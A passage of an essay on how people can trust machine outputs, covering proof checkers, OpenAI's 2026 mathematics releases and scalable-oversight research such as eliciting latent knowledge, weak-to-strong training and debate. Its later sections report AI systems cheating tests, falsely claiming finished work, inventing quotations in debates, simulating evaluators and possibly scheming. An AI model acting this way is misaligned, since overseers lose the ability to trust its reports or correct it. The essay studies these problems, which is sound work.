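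In 1990 a mathematician who had read Lam's paper had good evidence for the result, and an evidentialist would call her belief justified. By 2020 that evidence was weaker, because she would have learned of the missing patterns, but she could also rely on a new computation. A reliabilist would find it harder to call the 1990 belief justified, because a search that skipped 2,082 starting points could have missed a plane had one existed. In a 2025 talk, *The Projective Plane That Wasn't There*, Bright said that the scripts that translate the problem into logic still had no formal proof of correctness.

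## Checking an opaque system's output with a transparent program

The programs that repeated Lam's search left records that simpler programs could check. A mathematician who trusts the checking program has much less need to trust the search programs. Duede and Davey apply this approach to neural networks. They argue that a network's output gives only inductive support for a theorem. But if a suitable program has checked the network's proof, they think people can know the theorem a priori, even if nobody could read the proof.

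### The argument

Duede and Davey accept Burge's comparison between a program and memory only for programs that are *mathematically transparent*, meaning that their users can describe every step as reasoning they could do themselves. Appel and Haken's program meets this condition, but a trained network does not, because nobody can state the rules by which its weights turn an input into an answer.

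Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network on graphs (points joined by lines) that she already knows can or cannot be coloured with four colours. The network classifies every test graph correctly. She then gives it Appel and Haken's configurations, of which Duede and Davey count 1,834, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. The proof of the four-colour theorem needs the configurations to be reducible rather than four-colourable, but the argument would work equally well with a network trained to recognise reducible configurations.

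According to Duede and Davey, the mathematician now has strong inductive grounds for the four colour theorem but does not know it a priori, because the network has not carried out any reasoning she can identify. They compare the network to a mathematical genius, imagined by Burge, whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would justify believing the genius, but Duede and Davey would not call that belief mathematical knowledge.

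Even "strong" seems too generous a word, because the theorem follows only if all 1,834 verdicts are right. If errors are independent, the mathematician would need about 107,000 test graphs without a mistake to bring the upper bound on the error rate low enough for a 95 per cent chance that every verdict is right. The test graphs would also have to resemble the configurations.

If the network instead picked out one graph as impossible to colour, and the mathematician confirmed this by hand, she would know from her own check that she had a counterexample. Duede and Davey say the same about the record cap set of 512 points. In that project, a language model wrote short programs for constructing cap sets, and an ordinary program ran each one and scored the result. The system stored the better programs in a database and showed the model some of them as examples for its next attempts.

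Duede and Davey describe the 512 points as easy for a mathematician to check, and they are certainly easy to check with a computer. For any two points, only one third point would make the sum zero, so the check is to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third point is not in the set. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need 15 days without a break, though she could save time by using the symmetries of the construction. A program of a dozen lines does it at once, and anyone who can read the program can see why it works.

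In Duede and Davey's main case, a language model has stored a formal proof on a hard drive, and the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians write a transparent program to check it. At any moment they could say what the program is doing, for example that it is confirming that inference 15,435 correctly uses modus ponens (the rule that takes "A" and "if A then B" to "B"). If the program finds no errors, Duede and Davey conclude, the mathematicians know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. If the model cannot produce the proof, the mathematicians can rely only on its track record.

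### How a proof checker works

A proof checker compares symbols. If line 50 reads "B" and cites lines 12 and 40 by modus ponens, the program confirms that line 12 reads "A" and line 40 reads "if A then B". It needs no information about what A and B mean.

People rarely write proofs in the detail a proof checker needs. In Lean, a checker that many mathematicians now use, a person or a neural network writes a script, and helper programs called tactics search for the missing steps. The tactics can be complicated and full of bugs without making the result less trustworthy, because they pass their results to a small central program, the *core* or kernel, which alone can certify a theorem. Robin Milner and his colleagues introduced this kind of design in the 1970s. The core of HOL Light, another proof checker, has fewer than 500 lines of code.

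Other programmers can also write a second core and run it on the same proof, as Mario Carneiro did for Lean in 2024. His checker, Lean4Lean, runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original, but it can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

People still have to trust several things:

| What people trust | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The core | It accepts an invalid step | Keeping it short; running a second core |
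| The compiler and hardware | The machine does not do what the core's code specifies | Rerunning the check on other machines |
| The axioms | They contradict one another | Using a few standard ones and listing them with each proof |
| The formal statement | It does not mean what people think it means | Reading it, with every definition it uses |

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in the core of Coq, another widely used checker. Such a bug could in principle let someone prove a false statement. A mathematician would be unlikely to hit one by accident, but a network trained to get proofs accepted might find it by trial and error.

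In 2025, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got credit for some unfinished proofs because a bug in the user interface of Lean 4.9.0 kept them from being flagged. The bug was outside Lean's core, so a separate recheck of the finished files should have caught those proofs.

A second core does not address the problem in the last row of the table, because both cores check the same formal statement. A machine can check whether a formal proof follows the rules, but not whether its conclusion means what people say it means, a distinction Robert Pollack drew in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998).

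### Does a checker reason as a person would?

Real proof checkers don't work exactly as a person would, unlike the one Duede and Davey imagine. Lean, for example, checks a proof in a way that no referee would read a colleague's paper. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's core works out what kind of object it has been given and compares this with the statement, which may mean unfolding thousands of definitions. It can also accept a statement because a long calculation gives the right result.

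The argument doesn't need such a close resemblance. Someone who has learned the theory behind Lean can explain any single step the core takes and why that step cannot lead from true statements to a false one, but nobody can explain a network's arithmetic in this way.

It is harder to say whose reasoning the checker carries out. Appel and Haken wrote their own program, or worked with those who did, but most mathematicians who rely on Lean have never read its core and could not describe its steps. By Duede and Davey's definition, the core is transparent only to a small number of specialists. Everyone else trusts those specialists, perhaps with some reassurance from the agreement between separately written cores.

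The claim that the knowledge is a priori is weaker still. Burge's reason for changing his mind about testimony applies as much to a message reading "no errors" as to a print-out. The preprint of Duede and Davey's paper cites only Burge's 1998 article, and its footnotes don't mention that he changed his mind. Duede and Davey say in one footnote that they need to assume nothing controversial about the a priori, only that ordinary mathematical arguments are a priori. That assumption covers a proof someone works through, but it doesn't obviously cover a message about a proof that nobody has read.

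Even if the warrant is empirical, the checker keeps most of its advantage over the network. Someone who trusts the checker relies on experience to tell her that the machine ran properly and that she read the screen correctly, which is much less than she would need to trust the network to stay right about graphs nobody has tested. An evidentialist can therefore say that she has better evidence than someone who trusts the network. A reliabilist can say that a process ending in a sound check is reliable even if the network that supplies the proofs usually fails.

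### Two proofs that referees could not fully check

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq. He followed the 1990s proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, which needs only 633 configurations. Gonthier's proof covers both the part that Appel and Haken's referees had read and the part they could test only by running another program. It includes a proof that any configuration his program reports as reducible is reducible, and Coq itself ran the program on all 633. This is close to what McCarthy suggested in 1986.

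The proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to referee. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had developed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had some 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy.

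The *Annals* published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales had already begun a project to formalise it, which he and his collaborators finished in August 2014. The paper describing the result had 22 authors. Checking the nonlinear inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

The referees' 99 per cent was a judgement about a proof they had partly read, and nobody could say why they chose 99 rather than 95. The formal proof replaced that judgement with a much more specific set of things to trust. Most of the proof was in HOL Light, but the team classified certain graphs in a different checker, Isabelle, and carried the result over as an assumption. A sceptical reader therefore has to compare the statement proved in Isabelle with the one assumed in HOL Light, which is tedious but takes far less time than the referees' four years.

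### Checking a product without multiplying

Checking results is useful largely because it can take far less work than producing them. One example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose an opaque system multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and outputs C. Calculating AB by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. A transparent program can test C in fewer steps. It sets each of the n entries of a column r to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, calculates Br, and then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two columns are equal. The three multiplications of a matrix by a column take about 3n² steps.

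For example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50],

with a semicolon between rows, and suppose the system outputs 51 instead of 50. If both coins give 1, A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), which reveals the mistake. If the second coin gives 0, the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and the mistake goes unnoticed. The test therefore catches this error half the time.

The test catches any error with probability at least 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in row i, column j. The test misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, including row i. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total for row i by d, so at most one of the two coin outcomes makes that total zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh coins, it is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a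 million.

For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, but for matrices smaller than 60 × 60, multiplying them again would be quicker.

Freivalds's bound holds for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, even one designed to pass. Unlike an error rate estimated from a track record, it doesn't depend on whether the new case resembles old ones. The test requires exact arithmetic, and the coins that determine r must be fair and tossed after the system has produced C. Anyone who knew r in advance could easily produce a wrong matrix that passed.

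### Can such a test stand as proof?

In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject all evidence of this kind. Such evidence might mislead them, but so might ordinary proofs. Kempe's proof did, and a referee who is 99 per cent certain of a long proof accepts a far greater chance of error than one in a million. A random test also gives no insight into why the result is true, but mathematicians accept plenty of deductive proofs that give none.

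Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that Fallis had left out a social reason. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without knowing anything about its author. Suppose instead that an author publishes 20 random columns and reports that C passed with all of them. The reader can repeat the arithmetic, but she has to trust that the author chose the columns by tossing coins and didn't try thousands and keep 20 that worked.

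Fallis accepted in 2011 that the shared aims of mathematicians matter, but he denied that transferability explains why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. Transferability does seem a better reason for preferring deductive proofs than for giving probabilistic ones no weight. A reader can also rerun a random test with her own random choices. This gives her excellent evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, though it is new evidence she has produced rather than evidence she found in the paper.

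No expert can consider every step of a 200-terabyte formal proof, so the proof is not transferable in Easwaran's sense. But any expert can run her own checker on the file, and it doesn't matter whether the file came from a liar or an opaque network. This seems to provide most of the benefit of transferability. Unlike Freivalds's probabilistic test, the checker also goes through every step, so it leaves no chance of error if it works properly.

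### When the formal statement says something else

A checker can confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 = 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to say that the natural numbers a and b are equal has only said that a is no larger than b. A mistake that makes a theorem's assumptions contradict each other is worse, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

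Such mistakes are common. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving systems. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems.

A formal statement can also be faithful to the wrong source. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124, a question about sums of powers, from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. The proof was correct and surprisingly short, but the version it settled allowed 1 to count as a power of each base. A harder version that Erdős and his co-authors had asked about remained open.

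Translation can change a proof even when it preserves the statement. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the argument they had asked the chatbot to translate was wrong.

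Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest theorem in the Lean version needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

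They claim that the Lean code can't certify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. If so, people have good grounds for believing the theorem, but mathematicians who want to use a particular lemma from the paper have weaker grounds for believing it.

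Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). Their result concerns mathematical texts in general, with all their ambiguities, so it need not prevent a reader from comparing one formal statement with one theorem. It gives more reason to doubt that anyone will build a program that can do all such comparisons.

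### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 2026 publications show how much depends on whether a formal proof accompanies a result. In February its model attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, without formal proofs. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five attempts were probably right, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be incorrect.

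In August OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems, each with a proof in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the code did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. To believe those ten theorems, a mathematician has to read the formal statements and their definitions and check that the proofs add no axioms of their own, but she doesn't have to work through the 249-page manuscript.

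The release of 6 October was much larger and more mixed, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that "many of the proofs" come with Lean versions and that more will follow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 42 per cent and adds that, as of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, which is the part of the check that only people can do.

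Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ over who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

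People had not checked all 722, or a random sample of them, so having only three withdrawals does not establish an excellent record. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his own favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Mistakes in a paper that experts cannot follow may go unnoticed for a long time.

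Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs without Lean versions, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed too. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372 of them, about 9 per cent. The number of failures matters a good deal for a theorem with only a written proof, because a model that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to produce a wrong argument that looks right. It hardly matters for a theorem with a sound formal proof, just as it didn't matter how many bad programs came before the one that produced the cap set.

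Outright confirmations from mathematicians are harder to find than opinions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. One of the most famous claims is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, but that result is not a check of OpenAI's manuscript.

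Readers can at least sort the results by how they can be checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science, combinatorics and logic, marks the families that have Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, and some of those may be as easy to check directly as the 512 points. A mathematician has reason to treat the other results without formal proofs as she would an unrefereed paper by a prolific stranger whose work is often brilliant but sometimes wrong. Alex Townsend of Cornell told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have saved readers some of this sorting.

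OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logical problems, and a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics rests on a sound mathematical basis. It published the disproof, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that a Lean version followed within a day and that three specialists would lead the checking. OpenAI withheld all 1,147 pages of the Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, outsiders are in the position Duede and Davey describe, where a machine has reportedly proved something and nobody can run a checker on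 the proof.

### Claims that no checker can test

A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the problem was previously unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed. A proof checker could have confirmed all ten solutions without revealing the manager's mistake.

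Duede and Davey end by asking whether transparent checks could do for the rest of science what they do for mathematics. Such checks could verify a simulation, since engineers can prove that a program solves a set of equations to within a stated error. The simulation would still need validation, because no proof can show that the equations describe a real flood or the gas around a black hole.

Even less can be proved about a network that judges whether moles are cancerous, because nobody can define a cancerous mole in terms of pixels, so a checker has no formal statement to test. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular photograph would not alter the network's verdict. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the verdict is correct, since it would also hold for a network that gives the same verdict on every mole.

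## Accepting the outputs of systems more capable than their overseers

A biopsy can show whether a network was right about a mole. But people also want answers to questions for which they have no comparable test, such as whether a large program hides a security flaw or whether a new AI system is safe to release. If a system is better at these questions than the people overseeing it, they can't check its answer by working it out themselves. A proof checker can't help either, because the questions have no formal statement.

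The system may also be able to tell which of its answers people could check. Even if an overseer chooses at random among the answers she can check, a capable system could probably recognise the questions they come from by how easy those questions are. Random checks would then show how the system behaves on questions people can handle, which may differ from how it behaves on the rest.

### The diamond and the camera

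A standard illustration of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. A trained model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the predicted video would look perfect.

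To predict that video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow. This information is *latent*, meaning that the model uses it but people can't see it in the video. The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, for example when a weak system runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. They have to hope that a reporter trained on those situations will also answer correctly in harder ones.

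Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the model's own information into human terms. If the model represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answers and get the same score whenever people judge the situation correctly. They differ only when the video would mislead a person, which is when the answer matters most.

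There is some reason to hope for the direct translator because the model has already inferred what is happening in the vault. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating this information is the most natural way to answer. But people produced the training answers, so simulating people is also a natural way to reproduce those answers.

### A perfect record that settles nothing

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a more familiar case, in which a human engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct. Suppose she correctly labels 1,000 programs for training. The system then reviews another 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain bugs too subtle for her to find. An honest reporter that can detect these bugs compares with a simulator of the engineer as follows:

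| Programs | Number | Honest reporter | Simulator of the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: sound | 600 | Passes them | Passes them |
| Training: obvious bugs | 400 | Rejects them | Rejects them |
| Later: sound | 700 | Passes them | Passes them |
| Later: obvious bugs | 200 | Rejects them | Rejects them |
| Later: subtle bugs | 100 | Rejects them | Passes them |

The honest reporter and the simulator both have perfect records in training. On the later programs, the honest reporter still makes no mistakes, but 100 of the 800 programs the simulator passes are faulty.

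Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that her system is equally likely to be either of these. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after she sees the record are

(odds before) × P(record if honest) / P(record if simulator) = 1 × 1/1 = 1.

The record doesn't change the odds of which of the two reporters the engineer has, and a million more programs of the same kind wouldn't either. It does rule out a careless system, and it supports a low error rate on programs she can judge.

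Her position gets worse if she makes mistakes in training. Suppose she wrongly passes 10 of the 1,000 training programs because their bugs are too subtle for her. The honest reporter's answers differ from her labels on those 10, so it scores 99 per cent. A simulator that has learned the pattern in her mistakes scores 100 per cent, so training that rewards agreement with her labels favours the simulator.

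An engineer might train a system to review programs, using her own verdicts as training data. If a program she passed later crashes and investigators find the bug, she can check whether the system had rejected that program. If it had, it wasn't simply simulating her. But if she adds such cases to the training data, a system can score perfectly by simulating an engineer who has also read the crash report. That system would still miss any bug that she overlooks and that has never caused a crash.

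### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and his co-authors prove a general version of this result. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose a system observes o and someone asks it about a quantity Y. The answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

for every other possible value y′, where P stands for the system's own probabilities. An honest system can therefore be wrong. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable system that is in a position to guess correctly is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that developers could produce honesty by rewarding correct answers.

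Developers can only reward answers that an evaluator considers correct. The theorems concern *robustly capable* systems, which perform as well as possible on the training objective however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour one robustly capable system over another may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

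The word "may" makes this second theorem weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, but not that dishonest ones are likely. Training might produce honest systems 99 times out of 100, and people would then often do well to believe them. But people cannot tell from a good record on questions they can judge whether the figure is 99 or 9. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers.

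### Judging the process behind an answer

When people cannot judge an answer, they can try to judge whatever produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls the first method output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the arguments, or look into the authors' reputations and how the book was reviewed. Carlsmith is mainly interested in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because developers hope to have AI systems do much of that research.

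A detective believes a suspect's long and consistent alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have made up so much detail. If the suspect were vastly more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence, because he could have invented it easily. Similarly, a well-argued report from a very capable system is weaker evidence than the same report from a person, unless people also have reason to think that the system was trying to get things right.

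Carlsmith thinks people could learn a lot from studying how a system's behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones, even without much insight into its internal workings, provided it isn't deliberately misleading them. Suppose they can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3.

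The code example shows a weakness in this plan. The engineer can judge both level 1 and level 2, so a simulator would do perfectly on both and fail only at level 3. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes the same point, that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task whose results they can't evaluate. The essay *Automation collapse* adds that trusting a process without understanding the research it produces requires good reason to think the whole arrangement is safe. Anyone with such a reason has already solved most of the problem that the AI systems were supposed to help with.

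Carlsmith can reply that he is concerned with systems about as good as the best human experts, not far better. Experts could check much of their work, especially when it leads to experiments or to mathematics. This is a good reply for such systems, but it leaves open what people should believe when no expert can check a system's answers.

Experiments can sometimes correct mistakes that all experts share. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if experts wrongly agree that a powerful AI system is safe to release, people might discover the mistake only after it has done damage.

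### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study this problem using existing models. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a small language model stands in for the human overseer and labels the training data for a much larger one. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can check whether the larger model merely copies the smaller one's mistakes.

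They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

For example, suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 90 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75 per cent when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

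When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the training to encourage it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the weaker model's. The results were much worse when they trained it to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

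So a student can do better than its teacher, and training on flawed labels does not always produce a perfect simulator, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the diamond story. But a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large one to learn, or not worth learning, while people's mistakes follow patterns that are common in the text language models learn from. Burns and colleagues recognised that future models might be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a weak model's. Even the better figure of 80 per cent leaves a fifth of the gap open, and an overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell which of the student's answers account for it.

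### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than getting away with one, so that a judge who could never have found the answer could still recognise the better case. For example, a judge who can't find a bug in 10,000 lines of code may be able to see it when a debater points to line 4,312.

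Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. Many early experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after debates between language models, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76 per cent. Without the story or a debate, people were right 60 per cent of the time and the models 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

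These judges were weak because they hadn't read the story, and a well-chosen quotation could largely make up for that. An overseer who can see the whole program but can't understand it has a different problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in later tests in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges were weaker than the debaters. It also notes that some experiments made consultants defend answers they would not have chosen, which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

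That paper examines whether debate helps a weaker judge identify correct answers more accurately than consultancy or seeing the answer alone. It concludes that debate does help. Researchers can score the judge only in subjects where they can verify the answers, so the result is encouraging but doesn't directly cover questions that nobody can verify.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines how the number of turns in a debate affects judges of different strengths. One system answers, another criticises the answer, and in some versions the first system then replies. In preliminary experiments with an ordinary judge, the reply brought no benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge, reasoning that one who couldn't solve the problems alone would depend more on the debaters' arguments. Training with the weakened judge and a reply led to nearly the same accuracy as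 training with the ordinary judge and no reply, so a better debate can partly make up for a worse judge. But the paper also describes a critic that routinely invented quotations, or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, instead of engaging with the mathematics. A weak judge can catch an invented quotation by looking it up, but lacks the ability to catch a subtle mathematical falsehood.

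*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the most recent of these experiments, tests whether debate can lead judges to the truth when their prior beliefs are wrong, since an advanced system might learn to exploit those beliefs. Debate made human judges significantly more accurate and changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Consultancy made them more confident but not more accurate. With weaker AI models as judges, results ranged from significant improvement to decline, and panels of several judges did no better overall. In panels of copies of one model, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as correct ones.

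At present, debate seems to give a person a modest reason to believe the winning side, but a much weaker one when the judge is an AI model. This difference matters because human judges are slow and expensive, and developers would like to replace them with AI. The finding about consultancy also suggests that someone who asks a single capable system to explain its own answer may become more confident in that answer without being more likely to be right.

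Bowkis and his co-authors doubt that debate will work for questions such as whether a new system is safe. Debate can narrow a dispute to one point, but the judge still has to decide that point, which may be how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Experts often disagree on such questions too.

### Records that depend on the scorer

A capable system's record also depends on how people score it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, and gets 20 more past the tests by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if scorers count cheating as failure and 70 per cent if they count it as success.

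Scorers have this choice only about cheating they notice. Undetected cheating counts as success under every rule, so a high success rate may partly measure how well a model gets past the people or programs scoring it. One way to look for this is to set tasks that nobody can complete, because any claim of success must then be false. Bowkis and colleagues report that when developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These rates would not hold for ordinary tasks, but they show that a claim of success can be worth very little when a task is too hard.

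A track record can also mislead when people score only the part of a task that is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on problems that people solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answers.

Suppose an agent works on a problem that scientists have already solved, and its code runs and its experiments finish. Someone who looked only at the engineering might accept the result. The scientists might reject it, because their own work on the problem lets them see that the experiments don't support the agent's conclusion. For a question that no person has worked on, nobody would have that experience to draw on.

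### Handing the work over

Developers may want to give AI systems a whole programme of research, not just single questions. Carlsmith distinguishes having systems that do research as well as the best human experts from *hand-off*, when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Developers could have expert-level systems for a long time and still keep people involved.

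Bowkis and colleagues describe how a hand-over might proceed. AI agents and people together estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the risk looks low enough, developers put that agent to work, and it helps assess its successor. This avoids the need to evaluate a vastly superior system directly, because each agent assesses one only slightly more capable than itself. The plan works only if the first agent is not scheming and each assessment is sound.

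Their main objection applies even if every agent is honest. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those people are least likely to notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. The studies behind an assessment may also all share one wrong assumption. If ten independent studies each halve the odds that a system is unsafe, they bring even odds down to about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared assumption makes all ten worthless, the probability that the system is unsafe is still about 1 in 11.

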